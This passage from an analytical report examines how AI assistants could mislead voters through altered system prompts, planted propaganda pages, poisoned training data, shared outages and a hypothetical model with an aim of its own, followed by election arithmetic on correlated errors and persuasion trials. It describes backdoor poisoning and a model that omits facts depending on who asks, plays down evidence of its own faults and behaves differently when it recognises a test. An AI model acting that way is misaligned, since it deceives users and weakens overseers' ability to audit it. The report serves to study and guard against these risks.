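Removing that instruction didn't fully restore the old answers. In tests in April, Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also steering Grok by other means, such as further tuning. Grok might also have found different pages by then. In either case, publishing the system prompt shows only part of what shapes an answer. In 2026, Convovo's requests to Grok still included text that its researchers couldn't read.

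A harmful instruction may look harmless even when everyone can read it. Suppose the operator of the parent's assistant, in the town with the tainted wells, adds this to its system prompt: "For questions about water quality, rely on official statements from the utility." The assistant would then repeat the utility's press release and ignore an outside laboratory that had found the solvent. A colleague reviewing the instruction might well approve it, because it sounds like a sensible precaution against rumours.

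Random testing would probably miss such an instruction. If it affects one question in 200, an auditor who asks 100 random questions has a 39 percent chance of including at least one affected question, and must then recognise that the answer is wrong. Asking the same questions about disputed local subjects every day and looking for sudden changes is a better method. Comparing products that share a base model can then narrow the cause. If Copilot's answers about the water change overnight while ChatGPT's stay the same, and both run on the same version of GPT, the cause is probably Microsoft's instructions or its search index.

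An operator can restore the old prompt within minutes of learning about a bad instruction. A crude instruction may therefore last only hours, but a subtle one can stay in place until someone happens to look for it.

### Planted pages and the Pravda network

Outsiders can publish web pages for a company's assistant to find, even though they normally can't edit its system prompt. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that mostly copy material from Russian state media and friendly influencers. They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, which cites the American Sunlight Project, a disinformation research group. The group concluded that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist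 living in Moscow, had told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers to relevant questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in their paper *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal on misinformation. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring method, and for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They also argue that NewsGuard's figure includes answers that mentioned a false claim in order to debunk it.

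On 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda website. In most of the 34, the chatbot warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation, but about a third presented the site as one of several conflicting sources, which a reader could easily mistake for a real dispute.

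Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, not because Russia has successfully "groomed" them. Three of the 13 questions were about well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to these cited Pravda. All the citations came from the other ten questions, which concerned obscure details. Five of these, taken from NewsGuard, produced 14 citations in 160 answers. The other five, which the researchers wrote to match stories that only Pravda carried, produced 20 in 160.

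This is good evidence that reliable coverage keeps Pravda out of the answers, but weaker evidence against grooming. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a successful campaign would affect answers to all kinds of questions. They also argue that one aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies nearly everything. But a network that publishes millions of articles on every subject can fill data voids without knowing where they are. Its pages would surface exactly where nobody else had written anything, which is what the audit found.

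The audit also leaves most of the 21 false answers unexplained. Only four used a Pravda link to support the false claim, so the other 17 must have come from other websites, training or fabrication. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, although Copilot produced nearly all the citations of Pravda. An auditor who only checked for links to known propaganda sites would have missed most of the false answers.

Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users see such claims, because both studies used questions on which Pravda had published falsehoods. A random sample of what people ask would almost certainly give a much lower figure. The 416 answers came from only 13 questions, all in English, so they are weaker evidence than answers to 416 different questions would be. The tested models are also well out of date. An election authority would learn more from a new test with a few hundred questions about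 its own candidates and local disputes.

Copilot and ChatGPT both relied on OpenAI's models, but Copilot gave almost all the citations. This suggests that the search step matters most, and the difference probably comes from the search index or how each product ranked its results. In this test, a planted page that entered one company's search results didn't automatically enter every other company's.

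Planted pages are easier to spot than bad instructions if the assistant shows its links, because a reader can look up an unfamiliar site. They are also fairly easy to remove, since an operator can block a domain within hours and later answers won't use it. But someone must keep adding new domains to the blocklist, and the same false claim may arrive through the state media that Pravda copies. A blocklist also lets its owner hide sources, as the February change to Grok did.

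Another remedy is to publish reliable information on subjects that have little of it. If the town's local paper published the laboratory's reading where assistants could find it, the assistants would have a source that contradicted the pages declaring the water clean. Alyukov and colleagues recommend supporting good journalism on neglected subjects for this reason, and suggest that search engines warn users when few reliable pages exist. Publishing reliable information takes longer than blocking a website, but it also works against false pages that nobody has discovered yet.

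### What text in the training data proves

Blocking a website doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Many developers train models on Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 study by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, found 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network there in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

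Each monthly release of Common Crawl holds about two billion pages, so even the larger number, 40,000, would be only one page in 50,000 if all of them were in a single release. But their share of the text on a particular subject could be much higher, especially if few other people have written about it.

Pravda's websites give crawlers a full directory of their pages, which makes the pages easy to collect. Many newspapers ask AI crawlers to stay away, so a propagandist can gain an advantage by letting them in. The Communist Party's free newspaper in Japan may have benefited from being open in this way.

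A page in Common Crawl is available to developers, but that doesn't prove any company trained on it, since companies remove duplicates and filter out text they consider poor. The most suitable model DFRLab could find, a large version of Meta's Llama, had training data that ended in December 2023, before most of Pravda's articles appeared, so DFRLab couldn't test whether models had learned them.

DFRLab tested the model on older propaganda, giving it the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had collected that article at least 17 times in 2023, and the repetition probably helped the model memorise it. But the model reproduced nothing from Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages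 from one of its websites.

The RT result shows that the article, or copies of it, reached that model's training data, but not that the model would repeat the claim as fact. A model can complete a famous lie from its first sentence and still say that it is false when asked. The failure to reproduce the Doppelgänger pages is also inconclusive, because text can influence a model that can't recite it. To learn whether planted text changes answers, someone would have to ask a model about the claim with search switched off. Ideally, they would also ask a second model trained on the same data without the planted pages, a comparison that only a developer can easily arrange.

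DFRLab therefore goes too far when it writes that Pravda's articles will "almost certainly" skew future answers. It also cites an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic and two British institutes, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of very different sizes. Those documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is probably much simpler than teaching them a false belief that millions of other pages contradict. On a subject that almost nobody else has written about, such as the town's water, a few hundred pages might have more effect.

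Some propaganda fails by accident. A Chinese network called Glassbridge built pages whose text appears only after a browser runs a program. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run such programs, so it saved empty pages. The network's press releases used a simpler format, and the model reproduced one almost word for word. A small change in web design could have made the campaign much more effective.

A false claim that a model learned in training takes longer to correct than a blocked website takes to unblock. DFRLab says the only fix is to retrain the model from scratch, which can take months and be very expensive. Developers can also tune a finished model to correct a particular claim, or have it search for better evidence, but first they must know which claim is wrong. Filtering the training data beforehand is cheaper, but it depends on the developer, and DFRLab expects smaller companies and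 those that release their models for download to filter less carefully. A newsroom that runs a free downloaded model should ask how its developer selected the data.

### Outages that take rival products down together

On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and X became unreachable for many people at the same time, although three different companies run them. All three relied on Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. A change to one of Cloudflare's databases had doubled the size of a file that its software used to recognise automated visitors, and the software crashed because it couldn't handle the larger file. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was back to normal within six.

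A dependency map with a column for hosting wouldn't have predicted this outage, because Cloudflare carried traffic to both companies' models but didn't run them. The map also needs a column for the companies that carry traffic to each product. An auditor can often fill in that column within minutes from the public records of each product's web address.

Faults in common software can spread even further. According to a headline accompanying Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* in November 2026, websites around the world shut down after AI found a flaw affecting 70 percent of the internet. The headline doesn't mention AI assistants, but such a widespread flaw could easily affect several of them, along with the news sites people would turn to instead.

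A partial outage may be less obvious than a complete one. If only the search step fails, an assistant may answer from what it learned in training without making that clear. In the town, it might then give the outdated legal limit. An operator can prevent this by having the product alert users when a search fails. An auditor who controls a test version can switch search off and check whether the answers make the failure clear.

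Outages usually end within hours, but on election day that may be too late for some voters. An election authority should therefore make polling locations and opening hours available by telephone and on paper, and check that its website and its backup don't both depend on the same company to handle their web traffic.

### A model with an aim of its own

A fault could also arise in the model without anyone planting it, if the model develops an aim of its own. A model has an aim if its behaviour consistently pushes towards some result in many different situations, whether or not it has anything like a conscious wish. In the earlier example, a model had come to favour its developer's growth and left out a solvent reading because the solvent came from the developer's data centre.

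A model with an aim would be harder to catch than one with a fixed bias, because it could vary its behaviour with the audience. GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always named the Democrat when Convovo forced it to choose, so a few dozen questions would have revealed the lean. A model with an aim might report the solvent to a chemistry student, who can't do much about it, and leave it out for the councillor's aide, who can. If only one user in a hundred got the shortened summary, the summaries would look almost perfect on average, and an auditor who posed as 50 ordinary residents would find nothing.

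A better test varies the person asking, as Miyazaki and Hall did with their invented voters. The auditor could repeatedly send the model the same annual report on behalf of a resident, a reporter, the councillor's aide and an investor in the data centre, then compare how often each person's summary includes the reading. Differences wouldn't prove that the model had an aim, because an investor might reasonably get a summary about money. But an explanation would be needed if the reading was missing mainly from summaries for people who could act on it. The test works less well if the model can recognise it as a test.

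The model could also skew reports about itself. Suppose a researcher publishes evidence that an assistant leaves out bad news about its developer. A reporter asks the same assistant to summarise the paper, and an official asks it whether the finding is serious. A model with an ordinary bias might summarise the paper badly by accident, but one that favoured its developer might play down the finding to both of them, making it harder for people to learn of the fault. People checking a model's conduct therefore shouldn't rely on that model, or on another product built on the same base model, to read the evidence for them.

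Every product built on a base model could inherit an aim from it. The copies wouldn't have to communicate to pursue it together, because each would respond to similar situations in a similar way. No operator's system prompt would show the reason for this behavior.

No public case shows that a model has steered its users towards an aim of its own. The political leans found in Japan, Switzerland and the United States have simpler explanations in training, search results or instructions. In Grok's case, xAI said a person had changed the prompt. The absence of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a model that steered users skilfully would leave little evidence. Still, it would be wrong to treat every slanted answer as a sign of hidden aims.

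The most relevant evidence on whether a company can rule this out is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses whether misalignment in the company's models (aims or behaviour that it did not intend) could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic concludes that a severe, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the kind found in a model that behaves differently depending on its audience, it concludes instead that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges as a limitation of its assessment that this kind of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

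METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

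Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions after its comments. The review is openly critical, so the veto doesn't seem to have softened it much, but readers can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher one.

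The report and the review are also less reassuring about public information than about catastrophes. Leaving one line out of a summary takes far less skill than causing a disaster without being caught. Doing it for months, and only for selected readers, would be harder, but still much easier than the sabotage that Anthropic's assessment mostly covers. A model could slant the news about its developer without contradicting anything in the report or the review. Neither document covers the models of OpenAI or Google, which far more voters use.

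If someone found such an aim, the developer could withdraw the model within hours and bring back an older one. But the older model might have the same aim if it went through similar training. An operator with a contract for another company's model would have a safer alternative, and Microsoft's changes to Copilot show that large products can switch models. Finding the cause and training a new model without it would take months.

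### Comparing the faults

An operator can start reversing a fault only after someone notices it. A crude fault that reaches 400,000 people a day will have reached about 100,000 if an operator fixes it after six hours. A subtle fault that reaches only 2,000 people a day, with different people asking each day, will have reached 360,000 after six months. The table therefore lists how a fault would show separately from how fast someone could reverse it once someone notices it. The times are rough estimates, except where an incident described above supports them.

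| Fault | Who could cause it | Products it could reach | How it would show | Time to reverse once known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed operator instructions | An employee, owner or intruder with access to the system prompt | Usually one product or one operator's products | Off-topic answers if crude; a sudden change on one subject if subtle | Minutes to hours |
| Planted web pages | Anyone who can publish many pages, such as a government, company or campaign | Every assistant whose search results include them | Links to unfamiliar sites, mostly on obscure subjects | Hours to block a site; longer to fill the data void |
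| Planted text in training data | The same groups, if the text survives the developer's filters | Every product on the affected base model, and possibly rival models | The false claim appears even with search switched off | Days to weeks to correct one claim; months to retrain |
| Service outage | A mistake, software flaw or attack at a shared supplier | Every product that depends on the supplier | Products go offline, or answer without searching | Usually hours |
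| A model's own aim | Nobody deliberately; it would arise in training | Every product on the base model | Omissions that depend on who asks, or possibly no visible sign | Hours to withdraw the model; months to replace it safely |

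## Calculating what a shared error does to a public decision

A fault in one AI assistant that misleads a tenth of voters may reverse an election result or leave it unchanged, depending on how well the other voters judge and whether other assistants fail at the same time. Simple arithmetic shows when each outcome is likely and which quantities an election authority should try to measure, though it leaves out much about how people vote.

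### The effective number of channels

Suppose n assistants each estimate the level of solvent in the town's water, and each estimate has some error. Assume for now that each assistant's errors average zero over many questions and have a variance (average squared error) of σ². If the assistants' errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the n estimates has a variance of σ²/n.

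Correlated errors cancel less well. If every pair of assistants has an error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The 1 in the brackets comes from each assistant's own error, and (n − 1)ρ comes from what that error has in common with the n − 1 others. An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of channels:

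n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three assistants count as three independent ones if their errors have a correlation of 0, and as only one if the correlation is 1. The forecasting errors of the three models in Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* had an average correlation of 0.77, so their effective number is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Adding more models with the same correlation would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.77, or about 1.3. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 1.3 as the figure for three models, but the formula reaches that only with an unlimited number of them. Work cited in the paper puts the typical error correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones.

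Copies of some models also make more independent forecasts than copies of others. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ten copies of a Llama model were equivalent to 1.59 independent forecasters, and ten copies of a Mistral model to only 1.18.

The formula assumes that all channels are equally accurate and that the reader weights them equally. A less accurate channel can be the more useful addition if its errors are independent. Averaging two models whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.77 gives an error variance of 0.89. Replacing one of them with a model whose error variance is 1.5, but whose errors are independent, lowers the result to 0.63. A survey of AI forecasting, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), describes the same effect in real forecasts.

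The formula also leaves out any error that is the same on every question. If three assistants always understate the amount of solvent by two units, averaging their answers removes none of that error. The correlation doesn't reflect it either, because it measures only how errors vary around their average. For example, all three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

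### How one wrong answer can reverse a result

Voters choose between options instead of averaging estimates, so elections need a different calculation. Suppose the town elects a mayor, and the only issue is whether the wells are safe. One candidate would close them, which is the right decision, and the other would keep them open. A share s of the voters adopts an assistant's answer, and each of the others independently picks the right candidate with probability p.

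If p is 0.6 and nobody uses the assistant, about 60 percent of a large electorate votes for the right candidate. Even with only 1,001 voters, the chance of a wrong majority is less than one in a billion.

Now suppose that the assistant is wrong. All the right votes must come from the independent voters, who make up 1 − s of the electorate, so the right candidate gets a share of (1 − s)p. The candidate loses when this is less than one half:

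(1 − s)p < 1/2, which means s > 1 − 1/(2p)

At p = 0.6, that share is 1 − 1/1.2, or 16.7 percent. One voter in six is enough to overturn a 60–40 result because each follower who would have voted correctly subtracts a vote from the correct side and adds one to the other.

| Independent voters who are right | Followers needed for a wrong assistant to reverse the result |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2.0% |
| 55% | 9.1% |
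| 60% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 37.5% |

Theorists of voting have long studied this set-up with a human opinion leader in place of the assistant. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) relates it to the correlation between votes. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, and each voter follows the leader with probability s, the correlation between any two votes is s². When s is at the threshold of 16.7 percent, the correlation is only 0.028, which an auditor comparing pairs of voters would hardly notice. It can still decide an election because every pair of voters has it, so the errors don't cancel however many people vote.

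The threshold is reliable only for large electorates. In an example from Karge, 100 voters choose among five options, and each voter is 30 percentage points more likely to choose the right option than any other. A leader who is right half the time influences one vote in ten, which is well below the threshold, but the theorem guarantees only a 48 percent chance of the right result. The true chance may be higher, but a small council shouldn't rely on the table above.

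### One assistant, three assistants and a common cause

The calculation so far assumes that the assistant is wrong. Suppose instead that it is right 90 percent of the time and that 30 percent of voters follow it. The other 70 percent judge for themselves and are right 60 percent of the time, which gives the right candidate 42 percent of all votes. The candidate wins with 72 percent when the assistant is right, because its followers add 30 points, and loses with 42 percent when it is wrong. The town therefore elects the wrong mayor 10 percent of the time.

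If the same followers are instead split equally among three assistants, each assistant that is right adds 10 points to the candidate's 42 percent. Each is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but independently of the others. The candidate gets 62 percent if one is wrong and 52 percent if two are wrong, and still wins in both cases. The candidate loses only if all three are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

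Finally, suppose that half of each assistant's failures have a common cause, such as an outdated legal limit that all three learned in training. This cause occurs in 5 percent of elections and makes all three wrong. In the other 95 percent, each assistant fails independently with probability q. To keep its total error rate at 10 percent, 0.05 + 0.95q must equal 0.10, so q is about 5.3 percent. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.05 + 0.95 × q³. The second term is about 0.01 percent, so the risk of electing the wrong mayor is about 5 percent.

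| Assistants that are wrong | Vote for the right candidate | Probability with independent failures | Probability with half the failures common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| One | 62% | 24.3% | 13.5% |
| Two | 52% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 42% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The common cause makes a wrong result fifty times as likely, although each assistant is as accurate as before. It also makes the assistants seem more reliable, because a voter who compares all three finds a disagreement in 14 percent of elections instead of 27 percent. When all three agree, they are wrong about once in 17 times with the common cause, compared with about once in 730 times when they are independent. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as if they were independent.

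More assistants wouldn't lower the risk. If ten assistants split the followers but had the same cause of error, the town would still elect the wrong mayor in about 5 percent of elections. If that cause occurred in 1 percent of elections instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall to about 1 percent.

In this example, the correlation between two assistants' errors is 0.47, which gives an effective number of 1.5. The correlation happens to match the one Hossain and colleagues measured among leading models after adjusting for difficulty. The effective number measures how far averaging reduces ordinary errors, but the 5 percent can't be worked out from it, because the chance that every assistant fails at once depends on what causes the correlation. An auditor should therefore count joint failures directly where there are enough questions to do so.

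The benefit of independence also depends on how evenly people divide among the assistants. If one assistant had more than 73 percent of the followers, its error alone would reverse the result, and the risk would return to 10 percent even if the other two never failed with it. By Evertune's estimate, ChatGPT's share of political questions to chatbots may already be that large. Independence also helps less in a closer race. If independent voters were right 57 percent of the time, two wrong assistants would be enough to reverse the result, and the risk with three independent assistants would rise from 0.1 to 2.8 percent.

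### Did the models' errors reach human forecasts?

All of this assumes that people adopt what an assistant tells them. Spiro looked for evidence of this on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' estimates of the probability of future events into crowd forecasts.

Spiro's first study, which produced the correlation of 0.77, used 568 questions about events settled between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question. Some events had happened before the models' training ended, so the models may have known the answers. On 27 percent of the questions, all three were right and at least 95 percent certain. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.78.

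The crowd was much more accurate than the models. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three models. A forecaster who always answered 50 percent would score 0.25. A forecaster on Metaculus who deferred to a model would therefore usually have made the crowd's forecast less accurate.

The next study used 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast on each question before 1 November with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd tended to move towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20), but forecasts also tend to move towards the truth as news comes in, and the models were often close to it. After Spiro adjusted for this, the crowd moved only 0.2 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points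 between them, which could easily be chance.

This isn't good evidence that the influence was absent. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. By the paper's own figures, an 80 percent chance would require about 1,300 questions, rather than the roughly 500 that Spiro suggests would be enough. The comparison also ended barely two months after ChatGPT appeared, and it used answers from later models that nobody could have consulted at the time. It is very weak evidence about people who have now used assistants for years.

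Spiro also tested whether people had begun to make the same kind of mistakes as the models, by sorting 259 questions into five subjects, such as health and technology, and comparing how far the crowd and the models overestimated the chance of events in each. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. The crowd and the models both overestimated the chance of events in technology by about 25 percentage points. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people were copying the models.

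Spiro concludes that the models had learned existing human errors from their training text. This is plausible, and if true, people who never use an assistant may still share some of its mistakes. But five subjects are far too few to establish it, the later period had only 60 questions, and the change in correlation was well within what chance could produce. The models' pattern also appears to come mostly from the earlier questions, so events that surprised everyone would have made the earlier human pattern more similar to it.

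### Trials of persuasion

Metaculus forecasters are skilled and track their mistakes, so ordinary voters may be easier to influence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, with nearly 77,000 responses from British adults. Each person discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which the researchers had usually instructed to argue for a particular position. In one experiment, conversations of about nine minutes with the four leading models moved people's agreement by 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

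Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the settings that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A shared fault could therefore mislead many voters in the same way, even if the claim isn't tailored to each of them.

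In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) measured people's voting intentions, rather than their agreement with a statement, before and after a conversation with a model that favoured one candidate. In the 2024 American presidential race, support for the favoured candidate rose by 2.1 percentage points when it was Kamala Harris and 1.4 when it was Donald Trump. In Canada, it rose by 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. When the researchers told the model to avoid facts and evidence, the effect for Poilievre fell to 2.5 points.

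These effects are larger than those of most campaigning. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. But they point out that people in real campaigns hear many competing messages and can ignore a chatbot. Few people in the American experiment changed their vote. The researcher Lisa Argyle told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that the conversations mostly made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate.

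Conversations can affect what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the petition. The election example assumes that everyone votes, but an assistant could also change the result by making one side's supporters more likely to turn out.

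Participants were paid to talk to the models, while most voters are not. This affects the comparison with human campaigners less. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with nearly 19,000 conversations, in which AI models were more persuasive than expert human persuaders who had strong incentives to win.

These results suggest that 30 percent is a very large share of voters to follow an assistant. In the example, a follower's chance of voting correctly drops from 60 percent to zero when the assistant is wrong. If the assistant instead lowered that chance by 7.2 points, as the largest Canadian effect would suggest, a hundred users would lose as many correct votes as twelve followers. Thirty percent of the electorate using the assistant would then be equivalent to about 4 percent following it. That could reverse a 52–48 split among independent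 voters, but not a 60–40 one. With the American effects, the assistant could reverse only a split closer than about 50.6–49.4.

### Assistants that inform without swaying

Most people who ask a chatbot about an election want information, and a chatbot that isn't trying to persuade affects votes much less than one that is. Semra Sevi, Yamil Velez and Donald Green built a chatbot that answered questions about the parties from platforms, speeches and voter guides, and tested it in three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who belonged to no party. It improved people's knowledge of the parties' positions by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and by about 4 points on others, but had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote (Macdonald 2026). The preprint, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions*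 (2025), describes the effects on votes as weaker than those on knowledge.

*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, found much the same with 1,463 California voters before three referendums in November 2024. Half of them could question a chatbot that drew only on the state's official voter guide, and the rest read the guide. The chatbot's users did 18 percent better on questions that required reading further into the guide, and were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. A week later, when neither group could look anything up, the two groups scored the same. The chatbot had no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted.

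These results are reassuring about balanced chatbots, but neither experiment tested an inaccurate one. Both research teams chose reliable sources, and Sevi's team deliberately made its chatbot neutral. A neutral summary gives a voter little reason to change sides. People might have learned a false account of a party's position just as readily. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that election tools should ideally use a curated and verified database, whereas existing ones draw on the whole internet.

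The quick loss of knowledge in California may not offer much protection either. Voters would presumably forget a false claim too, but some fill in their ballot with the chatbot open, as Adam Johnson did in West Virginia, so they act on the answer before they can forget it.

People may also have little reason to doubt a source that seems neutral. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a chatbot that took its information from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. In a trial with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, users rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased, and said they were more likely to vote, according to *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026). Their trust was probably deserved, but commercial chatbots give advice in the same confident tone when they are wrong. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot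 voting advice could help and harm voters* reports that, before a Dutch parliamentary election, the national data protection authority found that popular chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often.

The best evidence on using several assistants at once comes from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), in which people made decisions with advice from up to five AI models. When all five agreed, they were usually right, and people did well by agreeing with them. When the five split almost evenly, the advice didn't measurably improve people's decisions. If voters behave the same way, they will follow assistants most readily when the assistants agree, including when a common cause has made them all wrong.

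The persuasion trials probably underestimate how often an assistant's answer changes a vote when the question is factual and voters have no view of their own. Someone who has supported a party for twenty years can resist a chatbot's arguments, but few residents have an opinion about solvent limits. An election authority could measure the difference by running a mock council election in which volunteers use an assistant that is sometimes wrong, and telling them afterwards which answers were false. The share of votes that change with the assistant's answer would be a direct estimate of s.

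### Votes that are not about facts

One objection to the whole calculation is that elections settle values as well as facts, and the jury theorem covers only the facts.

That narrows the argument but doesn't always reduce the risk. Suppose that 60 percent of the town votes on taxes and schools and splits evenly between the candidates, while 40 percent votes on the water. The water voters then decide the election. A wrong assistant can still change the result if only 16.7 percent of them rely on it, which is now 6.7 percent of the electorate.

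If 60 percent of the other voters prefer the candidate who would close the wells, the result reverses only when more than 41.7 percent of the water voters rely on a wrong assistant. If 60 percent prefer the opponent, that candidate loses even when every water voter judges independently. A factual error is therefore most dangerous where people are evenly divided on values.

### Friends and rivals

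The example leaves out that people also talk to friends and hear from rival candidates. Discussion can make a group more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews a 2018 study in which one minute of discussion in small groups improved on people's separate judgements. In a 2019 study, social influence made people more accurate and less polarised, even on subjects where they had political biases.

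The effect of discussion depends on how friends settle disagreements. Suppose voters meet at random in groups of three, and each group adopts its majority view. If 10 percent of voters follow a wrong assistant, 54 percent are right before they talk and 56 percent afterwards. If 30 percent follow it, 42 percent are right before and 38 percent afterwards. A majority rule strengthens whichever view is already ahead, so it makes the shared error worse once most voters are wrong. Discussion can reverse the error only if people with good evidence persuade the others more often than they give in, as a resident with a laboratory report might well do.

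Rival candidates have a strong motive to expose a mistake that hurts them, and in a national race they have staff who can look for one. In the town, the candidate who would close the wells has to know about the solvent before correcting the mistake. If that candidate's campaign asked the same assistant to read the utility's report, the campaign would miss the solvent too and couldn't tell voters about it.

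### When a shared assistant improves the result

The most serious objection is that an assistant may know more than the people who follow it, and so improve their decisions even as it makes their errors more alike. There is good evidence that assistants can improve individual judgements. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast six events. Those assisted by a leading model were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than those assisted by a weaker model that offered no forecasts, even when the researchers had told the leading model to be overconfident. The researchers expected the crowd's combined forecast to get worse as people's estimates became more alike, but found no consistent sign of this. With only six questions, a moderate loss of accuracy would have been hard to detect.

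In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that the effect of persuasive assistants depends on how good their information is compared with the alternatives. They cite an experiment in which chatbots improved political knowledge about as much as Google Search did. The election example shows how much the alternative matters.

Suppose the utility's cheerful press release has misled the town, so that each resident who judges alone has only a 45 percent chance of choosing the right candidate. Without an assistant, a large electorate will almost certainly choose wrongly. If 30 percent of residents instead follow an assistant that reads the table in the annual report and is right 90 percent of the time, the other 70 percent give the right candidate 0.7 × 45, or 31.5 percent of all votes. When the assistant is right, its followers raise this to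 61.5 percent and the candidate wins. The chance of the right result therefore rises from almost zero to 90 percent.

Given the true state of the water, the correlation between any two votes has also risen, from 0 to 0.03 by Karge's formula for a leader who is better informed than the voters. The earlier independence did not help this town, because most people were wrong on their own.

The same assistant does harm in the first town, where residents are right 60 percent of the time. It raises the average voter's chance of being right from 60 to 69 percent, but lowers the chance of the right result from nearly 100 percent to 90. Judged only by individual accuracy, the assistant would look like a success in both towns. When 30 percent of voters follow it, the assistant decides both elections and is wrong one time in ten, so over many elections it helps if the public alone would have chosen wrongly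 more often than that.

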